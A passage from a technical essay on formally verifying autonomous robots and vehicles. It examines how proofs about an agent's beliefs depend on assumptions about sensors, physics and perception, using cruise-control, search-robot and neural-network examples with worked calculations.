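When the wheels jam, even correct_sensors remains true, because the camera accurately reports that nobody is in the square where the robot stands.

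The program records each arrival before it sends the command to move, so the "visits" in the verified property are entries that the program makes by itself. Even a robot that could not move would satisfy the property. Any conclusion about the robot's physical search therefore depends on the assumption Correct_movement.

Read strictly, the assumption is also false of any real robot. Throughout each journey between squares, the robot already believes that it has arrived. An implication with a false premise is true whatever its conclusion, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a robot that takes time to travel. This is easy to repair, because the derivation works with a weaker premise:

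◇B at(X,Y) ⇒ ◇at(robot,X,Y).

If the robot ever believes that it is in a square, it is actually there at some moment. A robot that takes ten seconds to cross a square satisfies this condition, as long as no new command diverts it before it arrives. The derivation does not use the other half of correct_movement, that the robot believes it is in a square whenever it is there.

An engineer can also weaken an assumption by strengthening the program. Suppose the robot patrolled the grid for as long as it saw nobody, and AJPF proved that it would believe again and again that it was in each square. The only assumption needed about the human would then be that they eventually stop moving. But this robot would never decide that the area was empty, so it would search an empty grid forever.

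These premises are all-or-nothing. Dennis and colleagues would like theorems that include probabilities. Their example assumes that sensor data is right 98% of the time and that the agent's actions work equally often, and concludes that the agent avoids ever believing itself in a bad state 97% of the time. A rough calculation shows how much an all-or-nothing theorem can leave out. Suppose that the motors never fail, that the camera takes one reading in each square, and that each reading has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others. If the human is equally likely to be in any square, every reading up to the discovery is right in just over 90% of searches on nine squares, but in only a little over 40% on a ten-by-ten grid. The theorem does not cover the remaining searches. Showing whether a real camera comes anywhere near 98% would take separate evidence about perception.

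### From one robot to two

The same method joins the proofs of separate programs. When the search robot finds somebody, it sends a message to the robot that lifts rubble. Dennis and colleagues verified each program alone, with random percepts and messages. Writing B with a subscript s for the searcher's beliefs and l for the lifter's, they proved

□(Bₛ found ⇒ ◇Bₛ sent) and □(Bₗ received ⇒ ◇Bₗ free).

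A searcher that believes it has found somebody eventually believes that it has sent the message, and a lifter that believes it has received one eventually believes that the person is free. Connecting these two results requires an assumption about the radio, □(Bₛ sent ⇒ ◇Bₗ received). Together, the three implications show that if the searcher believes it has found somebody, the lifter eventually believes that this person is free.

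This avoids searching over both programs at once, but it still proves only that the lifter believes the person is free. For the version of the lifter that keeps working until its sensors indicate that the person is clear, proving even that requires the additional premise that whenever the lifter intends to free somebody, it eventually believes the rubble is clear.

### The safe distance behind another car

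In the cruise control, the corresponding premise is that another component computes "safe" correctly, which involves a physical calculation. Dennis and colleagues rely for this on work with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix program steps with continuous motion. Loos, Platzer and Nistor proved in *Adaptive Cruise Control* (2011) that cars obeying a certain rule never collide, for any number of cars and lanes.

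Their basic case is two cars in one lane. The leader may brake or accelerate as it likes. The follower may always brake, and may stand still once it has stopped. It may do anything else only if

x_f + v_f²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(A·ε²/2 + ε·v_f) < x_l + v_l²/(2B).

Here x_f and v_f are the follower's position and speed, and x_l and v_l are the leader's. A is the greatest acceleration of any car and B is the hardest braking. Every car can brake at b or harder in an emergency, and ε is the longest time a car takes to react.

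The formula compares where the follower and the leader stop in the worst case. Suppose the follower accelerates at A for ε seconds before it reacts. It covers ε·v_f + A·ε²/2 and reaches a speed of v_f + A·ε. Braking at b from that speed takes a further (v_f + A·ε)²/(2b), which equals v_f²/(2b) + (A/b)(ε·v_f + A·ε²/2). Adding the two distances to x_f gives the left side. The right side is the point where the leader stops if it brakes at B immediately.

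The preprint of the paper by Dennis and colleagues omits the term ε·v_f from this formula, which is the distance the follower covers at its current speed before it reacts. The omission makes a large difference, for example, when two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with A = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s², and ε = 0.5 s.

| Part of the required gap | With ε·v_f | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's braking distance from 20 m/s, v_f²/(2b) | 50 m | 50 m |
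| Allowance for the reaction time | 1.5 × (0.25 + 10) = 15.4 m | 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.4 m |
| Less the leader's braking distance, v_l²/(2B) | −25 m | −25 m |
| Required gap | 40.4 m | 25.4 m |

At a gap of 30 m, software using the shorter formula would deliver the percept "safe". If the follower then accelerated for half a second while the leader braked at full force, the follower would hit the leader at about 9 m/s. With either formula, AJPF would confirm that the agent accelerates only if it believes "safe", because the agent has no access to the formula. The proof by Loos and colleagues includes the term, so it does not cover a car whose software omits it.

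Their proof has its own premises, which are that a car's speed changes exactly according to its acceleration, that a new acceleration takes effect instantly, and that every car reacts within ε and can brake at b or harder. If worn tyres limited the follower to braking at 2 m/s² while the car in front could still brake at 8 m/s², the required gap would be 95.5 m, but software still using b = 4 would treat a 41 m gap as safe.

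The value of ε is a compromise too. If it were 1 second, the required gap would grow from 40.4 to 56.5 m. For cars that coordinate by radio, *Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers* (Loos, Witmer and colleagues, 2013) reports that a longer timeout makes an update more likely to arrive but lowers the maximum safe acceleration.

### Where the two car proofs fail to meet

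Dennis and colleagues conclude that their agent keeps to the constraints the collision proof places on a controller, but the property they checked covers only some of those constraints. In the model of Loos and colleagues, a moving follower without a safe gap must brake at b or harder. A car that keeps a steady 20 m/s towards a stationary lorry never accelerates, so it satisfies the AJPF property, but it breaks the braking rule once the gap is unsafe.

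The program has a plan that brakes when the belief "safe" disappears, and Dennis checked that the car then eventually believes that it is braking or safe again. But the collision proof requires the follower to react within ε, and "eventually" sets no time limit. At 20 m/s, each extra second uses up 20 m of the gap.

The driver can create a second gap by resting a foot lightly on the brake pedal, which could prevent the car from braking at b. The braking plan does not apply if the agent believes that the driver is already braking. In that case, the abstraction engine brakes only as hard as the driver presses the pedal.

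To complete the argument, an engineer would need to assume that the brakes respond within ε after the gap stops being safe, and that a driver who brakes at that point brakes hard enough. Measurements of the agent's reasoning cycle and the brakes could support the first assumption. Nothing in the car supports the second, so it would be better to change the program to apply its own braking or the driver's, whichever is harder.

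### Joining proofs from different tools

In a vehicle platoon, a person drives the front vehicle and the others follow it automatically. Dennis describes a system in which a BDI agent in each vehicle handles requests to join or leave. Some requirements involve time, such as completing a join quickly enough, given assumed times for opening a gap, changing lane and delivering messages. AJPF cannot express these requirements, so the researchers also used UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. They gave each tool a detailed version of one part of the system and a simplified version of the rest.

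| Part of the system | In AJPF | In UPPAAL |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | The real BDI program, one agent at a time | Simplified automata without beliefs or goals |
| Vehicle control | Random percepts, no timing | Timed automata |
| Communication | Random messages, no timing | Timed automaton |

AJPF proved that a vehicle with the goal of joining never starts to join if it never believes it has received confirmation from the leader. UPPAAL proved that if an agent ever receives a joining agreement, the vehicle that will be ahead of it has increased its distance from the one in front. Dennis reports a general proof that results obtained this way hold jointly for the full system of real agents and timed vehicles. She concludes from the two results that no vehicle starts to join until the gap has opened.

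That reading also assumes that a vehicle never believes it has received an agreement from the leader unless it really has. UPPAAL's result concerns an agent that *has received* an agreement, while AJPF's concerns one that *believes* it has. On a motorway, a corrupted or forged message could make the belief false, and the vehicle would move over even though both proofs remained valid. The simplified automata also leave out how the real agent handles unexpected events, such as an agreement it never requested, so the UPPAAL result applies to the real agent only if such events do not occur or do not matter.

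Dennis's other case is a rover that searches a disaster area for people. It has a camera for navigation, an infrared sensor for detecting body heat, a route planner and a battery monitor. One BDI agent chooses where to go next, and another selects and executes a route, or asks for a recharge when the battery is low. The researchers wanted to show that the rover will head for its charger when it needs to recharge. This depends on several components.

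They wrote a contract for each component. It lists the components that supply its inputs, the variables that it may change, what it assumes and what it guarantees. Two rules connect the contracts:

- If a component receives an input and its assumption holds, it eventually produces an output for which its guarantee holds. Anything true of the variables that it may not change stays true.
- If a component produces an output and another component takes input from it, the other component receives that input.

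The researchers modelled the route planner's algorithm in Event-B, a method for proving properties of system models, and proved that every route it suggests includes the target location. They used AJPF to verify the agent that chooses targets. They then combined the contracts by logical deduction to prove that if all the planner's routes are too long for the remaining battery power, the rover's current plan will eventually include the charging position as its goal, unless there is no route to it.

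Dennis acknowledges that one of the AJPF results is weaker than its contract. The contract requires the agent to choose the position with the strongest heat signal from any set of candidates, unless the rover needs to recharge. AJPF checked this only for specific positions written into the verification environment. The contract, which the theorem about the rover depends on, could therefore be false even though the AJPF result is true, if the agent has a fault that appears only with more candidates or different heat values.

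The contract also can't be satisfied when the rover doesn't need to recharge and its sensors have found no candidate positions. It has no assumption, and it requires the target to be one of the candidates whenever there is no need to recharge. If the rest of the rover ensures that a candidate always exists, the contract should state that as an assumption. Otherwise, the guarantee is too strong. A formula inside the theorem has a related error, because its last clause is PlanSet ≠ ∅, "there is a route", where Dennis's sentence has "there is no route". Taken literally, the formula would be true whenever the planner offered any route, including one that led away from the charger.

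The contracts also drop the belief operator. AJPF proved that if the agent *believes* a recharge is required, it sets the charger as its target, while the contract refers to a variable called "recharge". The translation is harmless as long as the belief and the variable always agree, which requires messages between the rover's components to arrive intact. The theorem also goes no further than the rover's plan. Proving that the rover reaches the charger would require further premises about its wheels, its map and the accuracy of the battery reading.

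### Safe-ROS: a verified agent that can stop the robot

Benjumea and colleagues extended the chain further towards the motors. Their inspection robot drives with ROS, a widely used set of software for connecting robot components. Its standard navigation package plans routes by probabilistic methods, which nobody had verified. The researchers left the package unchanged and put the one-plan stop agent beside it. A small program called the orchestrator forwards velocity commands from the navigation package to the wheels. When the agent sends a stop message, the orchestrator replaces these commands with a zero-velocity command.

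The researchers checked the agent with AJPF. They modelled the orchestrator in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that the model sends only zero-velocity commands while a stop is in force and otherwise forwards commands unchanged. These proofs imply that the robot does not hit anything only if every link in the table holds.

| Link | Support for it |
|---|---|
| An obstacle within 5 cm produces the percept "too close" | Tests |
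| The agent, believing "too close", sends the stop message | The agent's one plan; the AJPF property mentions only the belief "stopped" |
| The message reaches the orchestrator | Tests |
| The orchestrator then sends only zero velocity | Dafny proof about a model of the Python code |
| The wheels stop before contact | Tests |

The AJPF property ends in a belief that the program itself adds after the stop command, so it does not connect directly to the Dafny proof. A better property for this purpose would be that whenever the agent believes "too close", it eventually takes the stop action. The one-plan program should satisfy this property too.

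The Dafny model may also differ from the running code. Benjumea and colleagues describe an orchestrator that lets the robot drive again once stop messages cease. In the model, however, a stop lasts until a message cancels it, and the agent code in their paper sends only requests to stop. If the running code does let the robot drive again when the messages cease, the proof does not cover that moment, when an obstacle may still be in the way.

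The researchers tested the whole chain in a simulated nuclear waste store and then in a laboratory with cones and barrels, some of which they moved while the robot was driving. In the laboratory the robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold. In the simulation the agent intervened so often that the researchers had to adjust the navigation settings, which is good evidence that an unverified planner needs a supervisor. The tests are weaker evidence about timing. At half a metre per second, the robot travels the whole 5 cm during a delay of a tenth of a second between laser reading and braking.

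Benjumea and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover perception errors, message delays or uncertain actuators, and that they have no proof of how the safety of the whole system follows from the safety of its parts. Stopping near a hazard can also be the wrong response. The agent and the navigation software share one laser scanner and one computer, so neither can detect an obstacle that the scanner misses. The researchers regard separate hardware as the goal for a real deployment.

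### One model of the whole system

The alternative is to put the decisions and the physics into one hybrid model and prove the world property directly. The collision proof by Loos and colleagues does this, so its conclusion is about cars, and it includes reaction times, which AJPF cannot handle. Its main assumptions are visible in the formula as A, b, B and ε, which weakens Dennis and colleagues' complaint that large models bury their assumptions. By comparison, the premise that "safe" is computed correctly covers a sensor, a formula and four constants in a single phrase.

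The collision proof, however, describes hardly any decision-making. Its follower picks at random among the accelerations that the rule permits. It has no goal of reaching a speed limit and no preference for the left lane. One could write such goals and preferences in KeYmaera's language, but Dennis and colleagues expect this to be cumbersome, and they say that proofs in the tool generally take a lot of time and require highly skilled users. The result would also concern a model, while AJPF checks the agent's own code. With the automatic tools for hybrid automata, changing one part can mean analysing everything again.

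The cruise control needs both proofs. The hybrid proof shows which rule keeps the cars apart, and the agent proof should show that a program with extra goals never breaks that rule. Most of the danger in driving behind a lorry comes from distances and reaction times, so the hybrid proof covers more of it. The satellite that tried to move to two places at once had a fault in its logic, and a model that replaced that logic with a random choice would not have shown which choice the program makes.

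Loos and colleagues also divide their proof into parts. They start with two cars, extend the result to a lane of any length and then to a highway with many lanes. The later stages hold for any cruise control proved safe for two cars, so a verified agent could in principle serve as the cruise control.

Their example of why such divisions are risky is a lane change. A car changing lanes might ask the car ahead of the gap to speed up and the car behind it to slow down, which is safe for those three cars. But if two cars try to enter a lane at the same time, one in front of a third car and one behind it, the third car is asked to slow down and speed up at once. Each manoeuvre is correct assuming the neighbouring cars can comply, but the third car cannot comply with both requests. Loos and colleagues avoid the problem with one condition that every car has to meet, whatever manoeuvres its neighbours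 are attempting.

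## How much can be shown about perception itself?

Every argument that extended a proof about beliefs to the world needed a premise about perception, such as correct_sensors for the search robot or a correctly computed "safe" for the cruise control. AJPF cannot establish such premises, and whether other methods can depends on the sensor. For simple sensors, there is a theory of how to build a machine whose beliefs stay true. For a camera that has to recognise people, researchers can prove small parts of the premise and have to measure the rest.

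### Machines whose states carry information

In the 1980s Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling developed situated automata, machines whose internal states provably carry information about their surroundings. Rosenschein's *Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics* (1985) contrasts this approach with the usual one, in which a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence that states the fact or can derive one from other stored sentences. A BDI agent's belief base works in the usual way. A situated automaton can know a fact without storing sentences, as long as its own state reliably matches the state of the world.

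The match can be defined for a memory location *a* that holds the value *v*. M_a(v) is the set of all moments, in all the histories that the world's laws allow, at which *a* holds *v*. The location carries the information that φ if φ is true at every moment in M_a(v). For example, if a dashboard light can be on only when a door is open, then the light, when on, carries the information that the door is open. If the wiring can short-circuit, some possible history contains a moment with the light on and the door shut, so the light doesn't carry that information, even on days when the door is open.

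Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties*, point out that knowledge in this sense can satisfy the logic S5. S5 includes axiom T, which says that whatever the machine knows is true. The logic of belief leaves this axiom out. Here it holds by definition, because a machine's state counts as knowledge of a proposition only if the proposition is true whenever the machine is in that state. The difficulty is building a machine that has useful knowledge. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, add that the properties of this kind of knowledge depend in subtle ways on what one assumes about the system.

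Rosenschein worked out a construction in a 1989 paper, which Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990), in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, attached to a report for the US Air Force. The designer supplies four things:

- what each input value means;
- what each value of the internal location *a* is supposed to mean;
- what is true at the start;
- how the world changes, as a function S. If φ is true now, S(φ) is the strongest statement that must be true one clock tick later.

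These determine the machine. If the input is *u* and the location holds *v*, its next value is

f(u, v) = R(S(M_in(u) ∩ M_a(v))).

The update combines what the input means with what the old value means and derives what must then be true one tick later. The function R chooses the value that best represents this result, and that value may mean less than the full statement but never more. The proof is by induction over time. The location's first value is true because R chose it to fit the starting conditions. If the value and the input are both true now, then S gives something true at the next tick, and the new value is also true because it means the same thing or something weaker.

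A compiler called Ruler did this reasoning in advance and produced a circuit, so the running machine only had to pass signals through gates. In one of Rosenschein's examples, a location holds a lower bound on a man's age as a pair of numbers. The pair [1, 14] means that he is at least 14, while [0, 14] gives no information because the leading 0 marks the value as invalid. When the machine combines two valid bounds, it keeps the higher one.

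The construction would have changed the search robot, which never removes the mark from a square that it has found empty, if the designer had told Ruler that survivors can move. S would then not imply that a square that is empty now will be empty one tick later, so the compiled machine would have to drop the mark as soon as the robot stopped looking. If the designer had said that survivors never move, the machine would keep the mark, but its proof would not apply to a building where people crawl.

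So the theorem assumes that the inputs are true and that the description of the world is right. A pressure gauge may come close enough to meeting these assumptions, but vision did not. Rosenschein and Kaelbling used their theory to analyse two existing algorithms that recognise an object by matching features of a stored model with features of the image. They report that the analysis clarified the logic of the algorithms but did not immediately suggest how to extend them to less constrained settings, or how to compile a description of such a setting into a circuit that recognises things. They left both problems for future research.

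### What a network verifier proves

Engineers now mostly train a neural network on labelled pictures instead. A trained network is a fixed formula, a long chain of weighted sums with a simple non-linear step after each. The most common step, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Because the formula is fixed, a program can prove properties of it.

The property usually verified is local robustness. Suppose the network classifies a picture *x* correctly. It is robust at *x* if it gives the same answer for every picture in which each pixel differs from *x* by at most a small number ε. There are far too many such pictures to try one by one, but a verifier can analyze all of them together.

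For example, suppose a network looks for pedestrians in pictures of two pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1. The picture has x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.2, and each value may change by up to 0.1. The network computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and it reports a pedestrian if the score h₁ − h₂ exceeds 0.3.

1. The verifier bounds each part. Since x₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.0 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, h₁ is at least 0.5 and h₂ at most 0.3. The score is therefore at least 0.2, which is too low to prove anything.
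2. That bound is pessimistic, because it combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, and no single picture produces both. The verifier therefore splits the problem according to whether x₁ + x₂ − 1 is negative.
3. If it is negative, h₂ is 0 and the score is at least 0.5.
4. If it is not, the score is (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 1 − 2x₂, which is at least 0.4.

Both cases exceed 0.3, so the network reports a pedestrian for every permitted change.

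Each ReLU can force another split, so in the worst case the number of cases doubles with each one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly. The paper still verified properties of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

The tools have improved a great deal since then. In the 2025 edition of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, eight teams ran their verifiers on 25 sets of problems, ranging from the same aircraft networks to image classifiers with millions of parameters. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses bounding and splitting, as in the small example, and does most of its arithmetic on graphics processors.

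Network size is only part of the difficulty. De Palma and colleagues (2024), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, trained networks to be easier to verify. They used a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes and allowed each pixel to change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels. They proved that the classification would stay correct for about 35% of the test pictures. The network classified only a little over half of the unaltered pictures correctly. Ordinary networks classify more than 90% correctly, but verifiers can prove almost nothing about them at that setting, mostly because such small changes do fool them.

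Proofs of robustness are useful against an attacker who alters pixels slightly, but they offer little assurance about a car in traffic. A change of eight levels out of 255 is about 3% of the brightness range, and a cloud passing over the sun or a pedestrian taking one step changes a picture by more than that.

### No formula for "pedestrian"

The car's network must report a pedestrian for every picture that shows one. A verifier can handle the part of this requirement that concerns the network's output, but it also needs a formula that is true of the pictures that show a pedestrian and false of the others. Nobody has such a formula. If somebody could write it as a fast program, engineers would use that program instead of the network.

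Local robustness avoids the problem by starting from a picture that a person has labelled and assuming that the label stays correct for very similar pictures. This covers only a tiny neighbourhood around each test picture. It would cover the Tempe scene, in which a woman pushed a bicycle across a dark road, only if somebody had labelled a picture that differed from that scene by a few brightness levels.

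The aircraft networks do not have this problem because their inputs are meaningful quantities, such as the distance to the other aircraft, its direction and both speeds. One verified property bounds the network's score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower than the aircraft itself. An engineer can write "distant" and "much slower" as inequalities. The proof still relies on a simpler premise about perception, that a radar has measured the distance correctly.

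Some percepts are hard even for a person to define. Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, gave their BDI agent for an unmanned aircraft beliefs about what an approaching aircraft intends to do. If the agent believes the other aircraft intends to turn left, it turns left too, although the Rules of the Air prescribe a right turn. They used AJPF to verify that the agent makes the turn its beliefs call for. The evidence for the belief would be something like a dropped left wing, but a gust can also drop a wing, and no inequality separates the two cases.

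### Bounding the error that a controller tolerates

The missing specification matters less if engineers start from what the controller needs. A perception contract states which estimates the perception system may deliver in each true situation. Engineers prove that the vehicle stays safe whenever the estimates satisfy the contract, then separately assess how well the network satisfies it. This is assume-guarantee reasoning with perception as one component.

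For example, under the cruise control's safe-distance formula, with both cars at 20 m/s and the braking and reaction figures used earlier, the follower needs a gap of 40.4 m if measurements are exact. Suppose the contract allows the system to overestimate the leader's speed by up to 0.5 m/s and the gap by up to 1 m.

| What the software allows for | Measured gap that it must require |
|---|---|
| Exact measurements | 40.4 m |
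| Leader's speed up to 0.5 m/s lower than measured | 41.6 m |
| The same, and a gap up to 1 m shorter than measured | 42.6 m |

If the software delivers the percept "safe" only above 42.6 m, the collision proof covers every pair of measurements within the contract. The contract refers to metres, not pixels, so engineers can compare it with recordings in which a laser measured the true distance. But a recording in which the error never exceeded 1 m doesn't prove that it never will.

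The contract also handles small errors better than large ones. A camera error of 0.8 m, such as reading 41 m as 41.8 m, is within the contract, but a margin of a metre or two cannot compensate for failing to detect the lorry at all.

In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Mitra and colleagues (2022) derived such bounds for a lane-following vehicle and a farm robot that drives between rows of plants. They worked backwards from the safety requirement to the errors the controller could tolerate, and verified the controller with those bounds in place of the network. Then they measured how often the network's estimates fell within the bounds under different lighting, road surfaces and plants. They say that formally linking the network to the bounds is well beyond current verification techniques.

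*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) went further by using a second network in place of the missing definition of a correct picture. It studied the task performed by TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera on a taxiing aircraft to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is off. The study used a flight simulator and reduced each picture to 8 by 16 grey pixels, which still leaves 128 inputs that can vary.

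They then trained a generator, a network that draws pictures. Its inputs were the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading, and two further numbers that stood for everything else that can alter the view. They fed its pictures straight into the controller, which gave one combined network with four inputs instead of the controller's 128. Two of the four were physical quantities, so the question of where the aircraft would go could be stated formally. The verifier divided the possible positions and headings into small cells, computed every possible steering command in each cell, and traced the aircraft's possible movement from cell to cell. Katz and colleagues proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre.

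The proof covers every image the generator can produce, and the generator was trained on simulated views. The proof would not cover a wet runway with reflections unless the generator had learned to produce such images. Katz and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the range of plausible images the generator captures. This statistical measurement takes the place of correct_sensors.

### Adding probabilities to the agent's proof

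If perception can only be described statistically, the proof about the agent has to be able to use those statistics. AJPF's verification environment picks percepts at random, but the checker explores every branch without considering its probability. *Two-stage agent program verification* (Dennis, Fisher and Webster, 2018) adds probabilities to this search. The engineer writes each random choice in the environment as a list of options with probabilities. In an ordinary run, the program picks one option according to those probabilities. Under AJPF, it creates a branch for each option and labels the branch with its probability. AJPF then writes out the whole graph of states in the input language of PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. The agent's program doesn't change, because all the randomness is in the environment.

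The example was an unmanned aircraft whose radar reports 90% of possible collisions. The environment recorded that a collision was possible, and a weighted random choice decided whether the agent learned of it.

| Question | Tool | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| If the agent believes that there will be a collision, does it eventually evade? | AJPF | Yes, in every execution |
| How likely is it that, whenever a collision is possible in the environment, the agent eventually evades? | PRISM | 0.9 |

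The model had 16 states. AJPF took about three seconds to produce it, and PRISM took less than two to check it. A larger version, with a second agent for air traffic control and 22 plans in total, also gave 0.9. This is, predictably, the number the researchers put in, and they present the result as a check that the translation works.

The answer is less obvious when one flight contains several chances to fail. Webster and colleagues had earlier written a PRISM model of an unmanned aircraft by hand, with a sensor that misses one approaching aircraft in twenty. PRISM calculated a probability of 0.867 that, throughout a run, the aircraft takes avoiding action whenever something approaches head-on. This is lower than 0.95, probably because a single miss anywhere in the run breaks the property. If misses were independent, the probability would be 0.90 for a run with two encounters and 0.86 for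 one with three.

Webster and colleagues modelled only misses, since false alarms matter less for that rule. They also mention the standard such figures would have to meet, which is that aircraft regulators may require a single fault with catastrophic consequences to occur no more than once in a billion flying hours.

One can also design the agent language around the probabilistic checker. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (Izzo, Qu and Veres, 2018) compiles agents directly into PRISM, without AJPF. For each action, the programmer states the probability that a report of the outcome arrives, the average number of reasoning cycles before it does, and the spread around that average. Percepts get similar figures, which may depend on other beliefs. If no two plans have the same triggering condition, the result is a Markov chain, a model in which chance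 alone determines the next state, and PRISM computes one probability for each property. If several plans can respond to the same event, PRISM computes the lowest and highest probability over all the ways of choosing between them.

Both theorems assume that probability distributions for the percepts exist and are known. An AJPF proof against an unstructured environment doesn't need this assumption, so it holds whether a radar fails once a year or every second. A PRISM result applies only to a radar that fails at the stated rate.

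Engineers can estimate a perception network's error rates from test pictures. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues did this for TaxiNet in *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023). They ran the network on a representative set of pictures and counted how often it reported one band of positions when the aircraft was in another. They then replaced the camera and network with this table of errors in a PRISM model. The model draws a new error from the table at each step, which treats the network's mistakes as independent given the true position.

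### A detector that misses one obstacle in fifty

An invented example shows what such figures imply for an agent, and how much depends on that independence. A robot decides again and again whether to drive on. An obstacle is present in 1% of its decisions. The detector misses 2% of obstacles and reports one in 5% of the decisions where there is none. The agent believes that the way is clear whenever the detector reports nothing. On average, 10,000 decisions divide up like this:

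| | Agent believes "obstacle" | Agent believes "clear" |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle present | 98 | 2 |
| No obstacle | 495 | 9,405 |

The agent wrongly believes that the way is clear in 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 of its decisions, or 0.02%. Its belief "clear" is therefore right about 99.98% of the time. But if errors are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake in 10,000 decisions is

1 − 0.9998^10,000 ≈ 0.86.

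An agent that makes ten decisions a second makes 10,000 in less than 17 minutes. If it fails to detect an obstacle in two of them and drives on, a proof that it never drives on when it believes there is an obstacle still holds for all 10,000.

The belief "obstacle" is much less reliable. The agent holds it 593 times and is correct 98 times, about one in six. Uber delayed its car's emergency braking because of such false alarms. Adjusting the detector to miss fewer obstacles will usually cause more false alarms.

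To bring the 86% down to 1%, the detector would have to miss only one obstacle in 10,000, which is 200 times lower than its current rate. If a detector misses nothing in *n* independent encounters, one can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate of one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 encounters without a miss, or about three million decisions, since obstacles appear in 1% of decisions.

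Real errors are correlated, because an obstacle stays in view for a while and whatever hides it from the detector in one picture tends to hide it in the next. In Tempe the software never classed the woman as a pedestrian. Suppose each obstacle stays in view for ten decisions and the detector either sees it in all ten or misses it in all ten. The 10,000 decisions then include ten independent chances of a miss instead of 100, and the chance of at least one wrong belief falls to 1 − 0.98^10, about 18%.

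Fully correlated errors are worse for anyone in the robot's path, even though they lower the chance of making any mistake. With independent errors, a robot that missed an obstacle would almost certainly detect it at the next decision, a tenth of a second later, and the chance of missing it ten times running would be 0.02^10, or about one in 10^17. With fully correlated errors, that chance is 2%. An 86% chance of a momentary mistake may be acceptable if the robot can still stop after the next picture, but an 18% chance of driving up to an obstacle without ever seeing it probably isn't.

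Correlated errors also make adding a second detector less useful. Suppose each detector misses 2% of obstacles and one decision in 100 involves an obstacle. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same obstacle 0.04% of the time, and the chance of at least one joint miss in 10,000 independent decisions is about 4%. If half of each detector's misses come from glare that blinds both, that chance is about 64%.

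Rosenschein faced a version of this difficulty when he and Michal Irani extended situated automata to probabilities. In the original theory, if one part of the machine carries the information that φ and another that ψ, the two together carry both. Probabilities do not combine this way. For example, the road may be very likely to be clear given the camera's state alone, but very unlikely given the states of the camera and the laser together. Rosenschein and Irani therefore let the designer state bounds on a probability that are meant to hold given only part of the machine's information, but the designer has to justify those bounds.

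**Changed conditions.** A detector's miss rate depends on the conditions it operates in. Suppose the detector misses 1% of obstacles by day and 21% at night, and the 2% rate came from test pictures of which 95% showed daylight (0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 21% = 2%). If the owner then runs the robot only at night, with the same detector and agent, it will miss about 21 obstacles in 10,000 decisions instead of the predicted two.

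An engineer can give the model checker a range instead of a single number, for example a miss rate anywhere between 1% and 21%, and ask for the worst case. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses such ranges so that the guarantee can adjust to the conditions the system meets. The resulting guarantee is weaker than one based on a single number, but safer to rely on. It still depends on the range being wide enough to include the miss rate in conditions such as fog.

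### The assumptions that papers leave out

All of these results depend on stated assumptions. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) surveys 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on the control, verification and run-time protection of cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. It extracts 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from these papers and relates the two much as Dennis and colleagues do.

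They gave each assumption one or more labels, 637 in all, which fell into four groups.

| What the assumption concerns | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| The model, such as how it simplifies the system or how faithful it is | 53.8% |
| Outside constraints, such as other agents, people, faults and the tools used | 19.0% |
| Physics, such as the limits of the motors, timing and starting conditions | 18.7% |
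| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Safety was the most common guarantee, with 27% of those labels. Li and colleagues found that assumptions about perception made up a smaller share of the support for safety guarantees than for guarantees of feasibility or performance, even though mistakes in perception are a well-known cause of unsafe behaviour. Assumptions about neural networks were rare throughout, even where a network was probably part of the system. Most papers treated the network as another mathematical function in the model.

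The survey counts the assumptions that papers state, and researchers may state an assumption without ever testing it. But an unstated assumption is unlikely to be tested deliberately, and people who later use the guarantee won't know to ask for a test. Li and colleagues also warn that their choice of papers probably under-represents work on perception, that page limits may explain some omissions, and that some assumptions about sensors may have been counted under a broad label such as "model".

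Their example of a well-stated assumption comes from Yang and Ozay's work on controllers that sometimes lose measurements. The safety proof there assumes that at most *k* measurements are missing in every window of *m*. An engineer can check a log against that condition in minutes, whereas correct_sensors specifies no number to check.

Li and colleagues recommend that papers state minimum detection rates for the objects that matter to safety, limits on delay and noise, and how the guarantee weakens as those figures get worse. For results that involve chance they propose a form with two probabilities:

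Pr_D[ Pr_Ω[guarantee] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability concerns what happens on a journey, and the outer one concerns chance in the test data. Suppose the invented robot's detector passed 30,000 independent encounters without a miss. The inner statement would be that at least 99% of runs of 10,000 decisions contain no false belief that the way is clear, so α is 0.01. The confidence in that statement would be 95%, so δ is 0.05. Both numbers assume that the robot will meet obstacles like those in the test, in similar light.

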